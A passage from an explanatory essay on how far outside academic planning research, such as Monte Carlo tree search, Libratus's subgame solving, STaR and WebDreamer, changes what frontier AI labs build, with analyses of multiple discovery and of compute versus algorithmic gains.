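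The differences come partly from money. Anthony and colleagues wanted to learn position values from games played by the slow expert but couldn't afford the computing, so they used games played by the apprentice. DeepMind used games played by the full search. AlphaGo Zero also evaluated positions with its network alone, while the UCL program averaged the network's estimate with the results of simulated games. The games differed in size too, with 361 points on a Go board and 81 cells on UCL's Hex board.

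*Nature* records receiving DeepMind's manuscript on 7 April, 46 days before a small academic team at UCL released its paper, although DeepMind's paper was published five months after UCL's. Revisions during review might have changed the text but are unlikely to have changed the central algorithm. DeepMind therefore already had the method, and UCL's paper only gave it to other readers five months sooner. Labs don't usually leave a dated manuscript with a journal, so in other cases like this one, outside researchers may still appear to have found the idea first.

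### How common are multiple discoveries?

A few well-known cases of independent discovery can't show how often planning ideas are found more than once, because nobody lists the ideas that only one group had. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that others would have made many of the discoveries now credited to one person if the first publication hadn't forestalled them. He had gathered 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,434. Both lists contain only multiple discoveries, so neither gives the share of all discoveries that were multiple.

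Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in citation data instead. They used the disruption index, which compares three groups of later papers:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

$N_i$ papers cite the paper in question but none of its references, $N_j$ cite both, and $N_k$ cite only the references. A paper for which these counts are 80, 20 and 100 scores 0.3, which suggests that it has largely replaced the work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted papers as multiples if those papers displaced the same most-cited reference. For example, papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church are multiples because both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness.

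A few problems in the data attracted far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. The number of discoverers per problem would follow that distribution if discoveries arrived independently and at the same average rate for every problem. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's cases, in Simonton's and in races from the Protein Data Bank. If planning is similar, an average rate of multiple discovery would be a poor guide to any particular method, since ten teams might be working on one idea and only one on another.

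They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because two papers can displace the same reference years apart, and the second team may have read the first team's work. The count also starts from successful papers, so it leaves out breakthroughs that were possible but that nobody made.

The physics evidence is better. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, trained a model on citations to represent how later work uses each paper. They then searched the American Physical Society's journals for papers from the same year whose later uses were most alike, and found 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked the 80 papers in those pairs with more than 300 citations by hand. Of these, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of the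 64 were cases where the same authors had spread one result over several papers. The other 34 were independent, based on places where the papers acknowledged each other. The method therefore finds real cases, but this check doesn't measure what share of physics they make up.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied a similar method to 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Few pairs survived the filters:

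| Requirement added at each stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and similar later use | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both in an identifiable topic | 162 |
| Both in the same topic | 4 |

For a pair to pass a further check, neither paper could cite the other, and many later papers had to cite both. Huang reports one confirmed pair on the same topic and concludes that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics.

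That conclusion is shaky because nearly all the pairs dropped out for having too few citations to compare, which doesn't mean that their ideas differed. The check also excludes pairs that cite each other, while Kim's team used such acknowledgements as evidence of independence. In November 1974, two teams announced the discovery of the same particle, the J/ψ meson, and cited each other in the same issue of a journal. Their papers would fail Huang's test, and so would Yao's and Hao's, even if both of those had gone to ICLR. Neither study calculates a rate for physics comparable to Huang's figure for AI.

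The one confirmed pair isn't persuasive either, because the two papers don't appear to make the same discovery. Both are about robotic manipulation, but one is about learning the lengths that determine whether objects fit together, and the other is a benchmark for safe robot hands.

Huang's explanation for the low count is more useful than the count itself. AI researchers post preprints well before conference deadlines, so a team that might have made the same discovery reads about it first, then cites and builds on it. Huang also suggests that papers can look alike because they target the same benchmark, and that topics change quickly enough for one paper to become the standard reference before a competing paper appears at a conference.

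### Rivals who stop

A lack of duplicates can therefore mean that news travels fast. Suppose that when one team publishes a planning method, the runner-up would need another $m$ months on average to find it alone, and is as likely to succeed in one week as in any other. If the runner-up hears of the paper and stops after $d$ months, the chance that it finishes first and leaves a visible duplicate is

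$$P = 1 - e^{-d/m}$$

If $m$ is six months, duplicates appear in about 8 percent of cases in a field where news takes two weeks to arrive, and in about 86 percent where it takes a year. The idea is equally replaceable in both fields, but someone counting published duplicates would think the first had very few parallel discoveries.

Because deposits in the Protein Data Bank were kept secret, runners-up had no reason to stop. Planning research has no similar system. If Hao's team had been two months behind Yao's instead of one week, they might have built on *Tree of Thoughts* and cited it as earlier work, and nobody would now know that they had been close to the same idea.

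Some published ideas may have had only one group working on them. The published record would look the same whether or not others were doing unpublished work on the same idea. Interviews, dated code and records of abandoned projects could show whether they were.

### When several papers share a source

The three papers' appearance within nine days is less surprising because the teams had new models to work with. Meta had released LLaMA in February 2023 and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. Yao and colleagues' tree search depended heavily on a strong model. It solved 74 percent of their arithmetic games with GPT-4 but only 19 percent with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Outsiders couldn't have shown such a large gain years earlier, because GPT-4 had only just come out, but a lab can start on such a method before it releases the model.

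The teams also shared older ideas. All three started from chain-of-thought prompting, and Yao and colleagues trace their approach to work on problem solving by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon in the 1950s. RAP's rule for choosing branches, the equation given earlier, comes from a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. Anthony and colleagues used the same rule in Hex, and they adapted a formula by Sylvain Gelly and David Silver to bring the apprentice's preferences into the search. Silver later led the AlphaGo Zero work. UCL and DeepMind made their discovery separately, but both drew on research Silver had helped produce.

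Near-simultaneous papers are weaker evidence that outside research is replaceable if they share a source. Suppose an academic publishes a search rule, and two years later a university and a lab each combine it with a language model within the same week. The university's paper was replaceable, but the rule might not have been, and without it both papers might have been delayed for years. The two papers would then be evidence that the university made almost no difference but the academic made a large one.

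## When have small outside groups supplied a decisive planning idea early?

That search rule has a real counterpart in Monte Carlo tree search, which RAP and the UCL Hex program both used. It comes from two papers that three academics published in 2006. Almost ten years later, DeepMind made it a core part of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. If outside planning research ever makes a large difference, it should be in cases like this one.

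The argument for such cases is that outsiders lose less by trying an unusual idea. A lab with hundreds of people making steady gains on one method forgoes some of those gains when it moves them to an unproven one, while a doctoral student risks only a few months and some time on a desktop computer. Since most unusual ideas fail, a lab can reasonably ignore nearly all of them, and the occasional good one will then turn up somewhere else. Once someone has shown that the idea works, the lab can adopt it without gambling. It can then spend a thousand times the inventor's budget on the idea, so that budget is a poor guide to how much the invention changed.

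Nothing in this requires outsiders to be cleverer than the labs' staff. It does require the labs to have been busy with something else.

### A test for a pivotal idea

An outside idea is pivotal if labs would otherwise have waited a long time for it, no other group was close behind, and later lab systems would have been clearly worse or much delayed without it. A year counts as a long wait here, and a group within six months counts as close behind, though both cutoffs are arbitrary.

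The gap between an idea's publication and its first known use by a lab is the closest available measure of how long labs would have taken to think of it themselves, but it can mislead in both directions. A lab may leave an idea unused for eight years because computers are too slow to exploit it, so having the idea eight years early made little difference. A lab may also adopt an idea within a month that it would have needed five years to think of.

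When a group at another university was close to the same idea, as with the March and April groups, the winning paper had less counterfactual impact, but this does not reduce the impact of outside research as a whole.

### Random games and a tree

Chess programs looked ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. Nobody could write a good formula for Go, because most Go positions are too unsettled to score directly. A program can instead finish the game many times with random moves and average the results. Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that did this in 1993, but Coulom recalls in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that nobody took it seriously. A few researchers in Paris returned to the approach around 2000.

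Rémi Coulom, working alone at a French public research institute in Lille, combined the random games with a search tree. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006), he describes a program called Crazy Stone that plays thousands of games from the current position. It keeps a tree of their early moves, recording how many games went through each move and how they scored. Near the top of the tree, it gradually stops choosing at random and favours moves that have done well. The chance of trying move $i$ is proportional to

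$$u_i = \exp\left(-2.4\,\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_i^2)}}\right) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu_0$ is the estimated score of the best move so far, $\mu_i$ is that of move $i$, the $\sigma^2$ terms measure how uncertain the two estimates are, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a small constant that keeps every move in play. Leave $\varepsilon_i$ aside, and suppose a move trails the best one by two points. If both variances are 1, its weight is about 0.09, compared with 1 for the best move. If both are 4, its weight is about 0.30, so the program spends more games on moves it is unsure about. Earlier programs had cut off bad-looking moves for good, and so lost any move that needed a strong follow-up to show its worth.

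Coulom's other problem was how to value a position from the games played below it. An average is too low, because it includes games in which the player chose badly. The score of the best reply is too high when there are few games, because the best-looking reply is often just the luckiest. He tried a mixture that starts close to the average and moves toward the best reply, and measured how far each estimate was from the result of a search twice as long:

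| Simulated games | Average | Best reply | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 | 41.70 | 5.29 |
| 2,048 | 4.38 | 6.72 | 2.63 |
| 262,144 | 1.85 | 1.49 | 1.39 |

*Typical error, in points on a 9×9 board.*

Crazy Stone played its test matches on an ordinary PC. It won an online tournament against eight other programs, though Coulom attributed much of that to luck over six rounds. In longer matches, it won 61 percent of games against Indigo, a leading program that also used random games. Against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won only 25 percent, or 36 percent when given four times as much time. Coulom doubted that one search could cover the full 19×19 board. Within about a year, MoGo, a program from another group of researchers, was winning on that board.

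Coulom presented his paper in Turin in May 2006, and four months later in Berlin, Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) presented a cleaner version of the method in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated the possible moves in each position as slot machines with unknown payouts, and divided the simulations between the moves that had done best and those hardly tried. RAP later applied the same rule to language models. Kocsis and Szepesvári also proved that the chance of picking a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulated games grows. On artificial games with eight possible moves and eight turns, their method needed on the order of $8^4$, or about 4,000, simulations, while the full tree has nearly 17 million endings.

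Coulom had a rival four months behind him, and he described his own framework as similar to an earlier one by Chang, Fu and Marcus for general decision problems. Without his paper, Go programs would probably have started using this kind of tree search a little later.

### What DeepMind added

AlphaGo kept the tree and brought in neural networks to guide it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what a strong player would do. It was right 57 percent of the time, and the best previous system managed 44 percent. They improved a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, then trained a second network to predict the winner from any position. During the search, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + u(s,a)$,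 where $Q$ is the average value found so far and

$$u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the first network gives to the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The program therefore starts with moves a strong player might consider and tries other moves as the visits add up. It values a new position by averaging the second network's prediction with the result of one quickly played game.

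AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips. A version spread over 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. *Nature* published the paper in January 2016, nine years and eight months after the Turin conference.

AlphaGo clearly relied on search. One of its networks, playing without search, won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, while the full system almost never lost to any program. It is less clear whether AlphaGo needed this particular kind of search. Researchers had turned to random games because they had no good way to score a Go position, and DeepMind's second network provided one. A team with that network and no knowledge of the 2006 papers might have gone back to searching as chess programs do, though nobody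 knows how well that would have worked in 2015.

The long gap between the 2006 papers and AlphaGo also overstates the lead time. DeepMind didn't exist until 2010, and AlphaGo needed image-recognition networks and graphics chips that weren't ready in 2006. AlphaGo might still have arrived on the same date if Monte Carlo tree search had first appeared in 2010, but if the method had been missing in 2014, DeepMind would have had to invent it or do without. Neither 2006 paper passes the test alone, though the academics who developed the method over those years come closer as a group than anyone else considered here.

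### Thinking in the middle of a poker hand

The usual way of looking ahead works in Go, where both players see the whole board, but breaks in poker, where players can't see each other's cards. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever anyone plays scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. Against an opponent who does this, all three choices average zero. A program that looks one move ahead and fills in those zeros will rate every strategy as equally good, including always playing rock, which an opponent can beat by always playing paper.

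Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his professor Tuomas Sandholm dealt with a harder form of this problem in Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to work through in advance. As *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains, Libratus starts with a rough strategy for a simplified game that treats similar bets and hands as the same. When a hand reaches its later rounds, the program calculates a finer strategy for the rest of the hand during play. For every hand the opponent might hold, the calculation gives the opponent a choice between playing on and taking what that hand would have earned under the rough strategy. The new strategy must make playing on no more attractive than taking that amount, or only slightly more attractive. If the opponent makes a bet that the simplified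 game left out, Libratus adds the bet and calculates again. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives the details.

Other researchers had published safe methods of this sort three years earlier, but nobody used them in practice because they lost to cruder methods that came with no guarantee. The safe methods lost partly because they were too cautious, guarding even against opponents who reach the late rounds with a two and a seven, a hand any competent player folds at once. Brown and Sandholm relaxed such requirements and got the approach to work.

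Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals in January 2017 and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.) Its tiny team used millions of processor-core hours to compute the rough strategy alone, and Libratus used the Bridges supercomputer both to prepare and to play, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes "Superhuman" Poker AI in Science* (2017). A year later Brown and colleagues had a program that beat two earlier champions while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It looked only part of the way through a hand, then let the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest. This program needed little computing to run, but Brown had needed the supercomputer in the work that led to it.

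A team based mainly at the University of Alberta independently developed a technique similar to Libratus's for its program DeepStack, and posted its paper in the same month that Libratus played. DeepStack beat professionals, though not elite ones. Without Brown and Sandholm, the basic idea would still have come from a university at about the same time.

Their work is relevant here mainly because Brown went on to Meta and then, in 2023, to OpenAI, where he worked on o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released it in September 2024. Brown has said in talks that poker taught him how much a program can gain by thinking before it acts. This is a real influence, but o1 has no obvious use for Libratus's calculations, which exist to stop an opponent from exploiting hidden information. The general lesson that extra thinking helps did carry over, though OpenAI's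 staff could have learned it from AlphaGo or any chess program. Brown may have believed it more firmly than his colleagues and pushed for it sooner, but only people who were there could say by how much.

### A model that learns from its own successes

Worked solutions are good training material for a model that has to reason, but people have to write them, which is slow and expensive. *STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman and three colleagues, lets the model write its own. The method needs only questions and their correct answers:

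1. The model sees a few examples of step-by-step reasoning and attempts every question in the same style.
2. The program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
4. Training makes the kept reasoning more likely, and the improved model starts again.

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises

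$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,S,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a, S \mid q)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question, $S$ the reasoning, $a$ the correct answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of kept attempts, and $\pi$ the probability that the model assigns to producing that reasoning and answer.

Right answers don't guarantee good reasoning. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right half the time, so half of its bad reasoning goes into the training set, compared with a fifth when there are five options. The model also has to be good enough to start learning this way, and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) wasn't, even on arithmetic. With the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, STaR did about as well on a test of common-sense questions as GPT-3 with ordinary fine-tuning, which is roughly 30 times larger.

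A university team could afford all of this, but STaR may count as lab work rather than outside work under the rule for joint papers. Zelikman and his colleagues were at Stanford, but one of them, Yuhuai Wu, was also at Google Research.

Only seven months after STaR, Google researchers showed that a model could improve itself without knowing the correct answers, by training on the reasoning behind whichever answer it gave most often. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a December 2022 survey, describes this as a follow-up to STaR, so it isn't evidence of independent discovery. But STaR's cycle resembles expert iteration, which DeepMind already had in 2017, so even without STaR some lab would probably have tried something like it on language models before long. Later versions look much alike, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups STaR with two newer methods, one from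 Google DeepMind and one from Alibaba, under the core idea of sampling solutions and checking them.

Outsiders can't tell whether the big reasoning models depend on STaR, which is the most important question about it. Reuters reported in July 2024, citing an unnamed source, that a secret OpenAI project called Strawberry had similarities to STaR. The project became o1 two months later. Similarities would be expected whether OpenAI had built on the Stanford paper or had worked forward from AlphaGo Zero or its own earlier training on worked mathematics.

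DeepMind's AlphaGo paper cites both 2006 papers and reports how well the system played with parts removed, so we can discuss how much AlphaGo depended on the outside work. OpenAI has published neither kind of evidence for o1, so we can't tell whether o1 relied heavily on outside research or OpenAI developed the ideas first.

### Imagining the next web page

An agent that shops or books travel on live websites can't explore freely, because some actions, such as placing an order, have consequences. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), from a team led by Yu Gu at Ohio State University, proposes using a language model to predict the results of actions before the agent takes them. In their system, WebDreamer, one language model proposes the actions, describes the page each would lead to and evaluates the results. The agent looks at the real page after every action and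 plans again.

The first version of WebDreamer called an existing commercial model and needed no training. On a standard set of visual web tasks, it completed about a third more tasks than the same model choosing one action at a time. A search that actually tried the actions did somewhat better, but it took several times as long and works only on sites that can be reset. Gu's team later trained a small world model, Dreamer-7B, on more than 3.1 million automatically generated web interactions.

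This case fails the test on rivals, because researchers would have had much the same idea for web agents without Gu's paper. RAP had used a language model this way 18 months earlier, though for stacking blocks and similar puzzles. In October 2024, the month before WebDreamer appeared, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul posted *Web Agents with World Models*, which trains a model to predict how a page will change.

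Removing all of this outside work might have mattered more. In October 2025, researchers from Meta and Ohio State, including members of the WebDreamer team, posted *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. One of its two methods trains an agent to predict the results of its own actions before teaching it which actions to choose. The agent learns the world model during training, so it doesn't have to simulate anything when it acts. A lab thus publicly took up a closely related idea within a year, with some of the same people. But this research paper isn't evidence that Meta's products work this way.

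### Reading the paper or hiring the person

Kai Zhang worked on both WebDreamer and the Meta paper and, like Brown, brought his knowledge with him. AlphaGo had much stronger ties of this kind. David Silver, who led the project, earned his doctorate at the University of Alberta. Coulom co-supervised the doctorate of Aja Huang, who wrote a Go program that won the 2010 Computer Olympiad and was a postdoctoral researcher at Alberta in 2011–12 before joining DeepMind. The University of Alberta's *Current Research Group Members* lists Huang as AlphaGo's lead programmer. Marc Lanctot, another member of the team, had also been at Alberta.

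In an article on its website, *deep minds master the game of go*, the university counted 14 publications by its researchers and alumni among the AlphaGo paper's references. Martin Müller, who had worked on computer Go there for 30 years, told the university he used to say the field was "one or two good ideas away" from challenging the top players. He thought AlphaGo had supplied those ideas, along with a great deal of engineering, staff and computing. Much of the skill that engineering required isn't in any paper, and DeepMind got it by employing people who had already built Go programs.

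A published paper reaches every lab at once. A new employee brings the idea to one lab, along with the knowledge of what went wrong the first six times, and may persuade colleagues to try it. The two routes can also replace each other, which makes it easy to exaggerate either one. Suppose a lab would take this long to get a planning method working:

| | Inventor stays at university | Lab hires inventor |
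|---|---|---|
| No paper | 12 months | 2 months |
| Paper published | 3 months | 1 month |

The paper saves nine months if the inventor stays at the university, but only one if the lab hires her. Crediting the paper with nine months and the hire with ten counts most of the gain twice. A researcher who doesn't publish a method for fear of speeding up AI, and then joins a lab, prevents very little of that speedup.

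The distinction between people and papers also affects which outside activity gets the credit. If AlphaGo depended more on Silver and Huang than on the papers they had read, then the decisive contribution was years of academic training, and a nonprofit that publishes methods but trains nobody shouldn't expect the same influence. But labs choose whom to hire partly by reading papers, so Huang and Brown might never have had the chance to help without their published work.

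### The ideas nobody remembers

All four cases are well known because they succeeded, and a history based on such cases will make outside research look more productive than it is. A fairer count would start with a list of ideas compiled before anyone knew which would succeed.

Coulom's 2006 paper reviews several ways of deciding which moves deserve more simulated games, including permanent pruning, statistical formulas for picking the best of several options, and the slot-machine methods, which prevailed. His own contributions had mixed success. He called simple averaging "very inefficient" and presented his mixture as the main improvement over earlier programs, yet AlphaGo values its moves by simple averaging. The growing tree of sampled games lasted, and perhaps so did his observation that the move with the most games is a safer choice than the one with the highest score, since AlphaGo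 also plays its most-visited move.

STaR led to more follow-up work. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists seven extensions, including one that trains a separate checker on right and wrong solutions, one that rewards a model for asking useful questions, and one that does informal reasoning before each step of a formal proof. Some of the seven came from companies. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them changed how labs train their models. The list is also biased toward success, because it includes only extensions that someone thought worth citing.

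Nobody seems to know what share of outside planning ideas come to nothing, and the answer matters more for some purposes than others. Suppose outside groups publish 200 planning ideas, of which four each reach the labs two years early and 196 have no effect. The average lead time is

$$\frac{4 \times 24 + 196 \times 0}{200} = 0.48 \text{ months}$$

or about two weeks. With 2,000 ideas and the same four successes, it is a day and a half. A funder choosing among untested proposals needs this average, and remembered cases can't supply it because they give only the four. But the four methods still arrived two years early, however many others failed, so the failures are no argument that outside research as a whole makes no difference.

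Someone could estimate the missing success rate by tracing what happened to every planning paper from one conference, say in 2016. Lab secrecy would make some successes look like failures, and so would checking too soon. Anyone who looked back in 2003 at the papers of 1993 would have counted Brügmann's Go program as a failure.

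## How much can an outside idea change systems built on vast compute?

A planning idea can reach a lab two years early and still change little if agents improve mainly because labs train them with more compute. AlphaGo used a search method from academics and many of DeepMind's chips, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. For language models, researchers have enough data to try to estimate how much of the improvement came from ideas and how much from compute.

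### Effective compute

Researchers compare better methods with bigger training runs by measuring both in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. Suppose a lab trains a model with $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and a new method could have produced an equally good model with a third as many. If the lab uses the new method with the full $10^{25}$ operations, its effective compute triples without any extra chips, and it gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with $3 \times 10^{25}$.

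A planning method applied after training can be measured by how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement. Suppose an agent completes 40 percent of its tasks without the method and 50 percent with it. If the lab could also have reached 50 percent by training the model with three times as much compute, the method has what researchers call a compute-equivalent gain of three. This measure leaves out the compute needed to run the method, which can be large. An agent that drafts eight repairs before choosing one writes about eight times as much on every task.

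### Five thousand times the compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered training compute and benchmark scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The benchmark, MMLU-Pro, is a set of hard multiple-choice questions. They predicted each model's score from its training compute, the period in which it came out and the company that made it:

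$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. $\delta_t$ stands for methods that the whole industry had by period $t$, $\nu_j$ for the advantage of developer $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ for effects specific to model $i$. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100 percent.

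Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, and the shared methods of the last period (from July 2024) added 0.69 compared with those of the first (up to September 2023). The newer methods therefore had the same effect as increasing compute by a factor of $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5. Over the same time, the compute behind the best-scoring model grew roughly 5,000-fold. Mertens and his co-authors conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier.

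They also broke down the rise from the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They did the same for how the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent got smaller over time.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model (30% to 85%) | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
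| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

*Figures are rounded, so the first column doesn't add up exactly.*

Performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so comparing 7.5 directly with 5,000 exaggerates the gap. The 5,000-fold increase in compute is 3.7 tenfold steps, and the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is almost one. Shared methods therefore did about a quarter as much as compute to raise the top score, which is modest but not trivial.

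Outside groups produced only some of those shared methods, since labs publish too. But their contribution could still be larger than the 7.5. If only one company adopted an outside idea, the regression attributes the gain to that company, and if an idea made it worthwhile to train a much larger model, the regression attributes most of the gain to compute.

Methods mattered more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15 percent fell about 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. An outside planning method could have the same uneven effect. It could let a small company's agent do what a frontier lab's agent did last year, without making the first agent to reach a new level arrive any sooner. Someone worried about misuse may care a good deal about when a capability becomes cheap, but the left-hand column is the relevant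 one for when it first appears.

The frontier figures rely on one website's estimates of the compute behind closed models such as GPT-4.5, but leaving out the 16 models with such estimates didn't change the general pattern. The main analysis also excludes ten models trained to reason at length, including o1, because the data don't record how much compute they use while answering. This is a more serious problem for anyone interested in planning. When the researchers put these models back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, have estimated that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. If so, this one change added more than all the shared methods in the regression.

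### From answering questions to finishing tasks

MMLU-Pro asks for one answer at a time, while an agent that repairs software may take a hundred actions and ruin the job with one of them. A method can matter much more for long tasks than a question-answering test would suggest. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out a simple model of why. If every step must succeed and each fails independently with probability $\epsilon$, the longest task that an agent completes with probability $q$ has

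$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\epsilon}$$

steps. An agent that gets 1 percent of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If a planning method catches half of those errors, the figure rises to about 138. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would move the score from 99 to 99.5 percent, and hardly anyone would notice.

Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate through training alone takes about 90 times as much training compute. A planning method that halved the error rate would therefore match a roughly 90-fold increase in training compute, far above the factor of 7.5 that Mertens and colleagues found for shared methods.

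The number shouldn't be taken literally. Real agents notice and undo some of their mistakes, and a misunderstanding of the code can spoil many steps at once. Present planners would also struggle to catch half of all errors. Sun and colleagues' predictions were wrong often enough to lower a coding agent's success rate, so a planner that relied on them would introduce some new errors. But the model does show why we can't assume that methods matter as little for agents as they do for question answering.

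Greater compute can still give a lab a lasting lead on long tasks. A test score stops at 100 percent, so a group with a fixed budget eventually catches up as chips and shared methods improve. Task length has no such limit and, in the same simple model, keeps growing as a power of training compute, so a lab that keeps expanding its compute will stay ahead of everyone who doesn't. A planning method could double the task length of both the lab's agent and the small group's agent without changing the lab's relative lead.

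### Gains that appear only at large scale

Outside groups usually have to test their training methods on small models, which is a poor way to spot the most important methods. Earlier researchers estimated that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its modern parts with older ones, and measured how much extra compute it then needed.

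Most of the tested changes each gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers, they gave a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the changes fix the same weakness. A planning method may overlap with other improvements in the same way, so a gain measured on a plain agent will probably be smaller on a lab's agent that already has several of them.

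To find the missing efficiency, Gundlach's team trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute:

| Training run | Compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer |
|---|---|
| Small experiment, easier target | 7.9 times as much |
| Small experiment, harder target | 29 times as much |
| Typical of 2017 | about 77 times as much |
| Typical of 2023 | about 352 times as much |

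The 2023 figure is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so it could be well off. It also assumes an early rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. A better rule from 2022 added another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

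Both came from companies, perhaps because only companies could afford to discover them. Google researchers introduced the transformer, and DeepMind published the better rule. But the transformer relied on attention, a technique for letting a network weigh different parts of its input, which academics had published in 2014. Those academics could show that attention helped with translation, but not how much it would help in a training run thousands of times larger.

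Suppose a university group invents a way to train world models and finds that it is worth a factor of 1.2 at $10^{18}$ operations, which could easily be noise. If the factor doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, it will reach 9.6 at $10^{24}$. Another group's method might be worth a factor of 3 in the small experiment but halve with every hundredfold increase, falling to about 0.4 at $10^{24}$, which is worse than not using the method. A lab researcher who reads both papers would naturally try the second method first, even though only the first helps at large scale.

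Outside publication of such methods is therefore worth less than the paper's date suggests. The lab still has to run the experiment that shows whether the idea works, and it may be slow to spend scarce chips on a 1.2-fold gain. But a lab may take years to try an unpromising idea that nobody has written up, so a paper that prompts the lab to try it could lead to that test much earlier.

Planning code that runs on top of a finished model is easier for outsiders to test, because they can pay to use the model. Yao and colleagues tested their tree search on GPT-4 without training it, and would have missed most of the gain if they had used a small model of their own. But outsiders can't pay to use the stronger models that labs haven't released.

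### What planning code adds to current agents

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed published results on prompting, tools, scaffolding and other additions to a trained model. Most of these additions improved performance on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning, where a method needed it, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

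These estimates favour outside groups, which can afford such methods, but the estimates are three years old. Labs have since trained models to reason at length before answering, so models now do some of what scaffolds did in 2023, and adding it again from outside would help less.

Sun and colleagues' bug-fixing system gives a more recent figure. Choosing among eight repairs raised its score from 55.0 to 68.2 percent, an increase of 0.56 in log-odds. If coding scores responded to compute as MMLU-Pro scores do in Mertens and colleagues' full sample, matching that gain would take about 5 times as much compute. Extra compute helps less among the larger models from major developers, where a tenfold increase adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, so a planning method with the same gain would replace a roughly 16-fold increase in compute.

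Both numbers are estimates that assume coding scores follow a particular slope, which nobody has shown. The scoring model also had access to a correct repair. Any sensible method of choosing among eight attempts might capture part of the gain without a learned world model.

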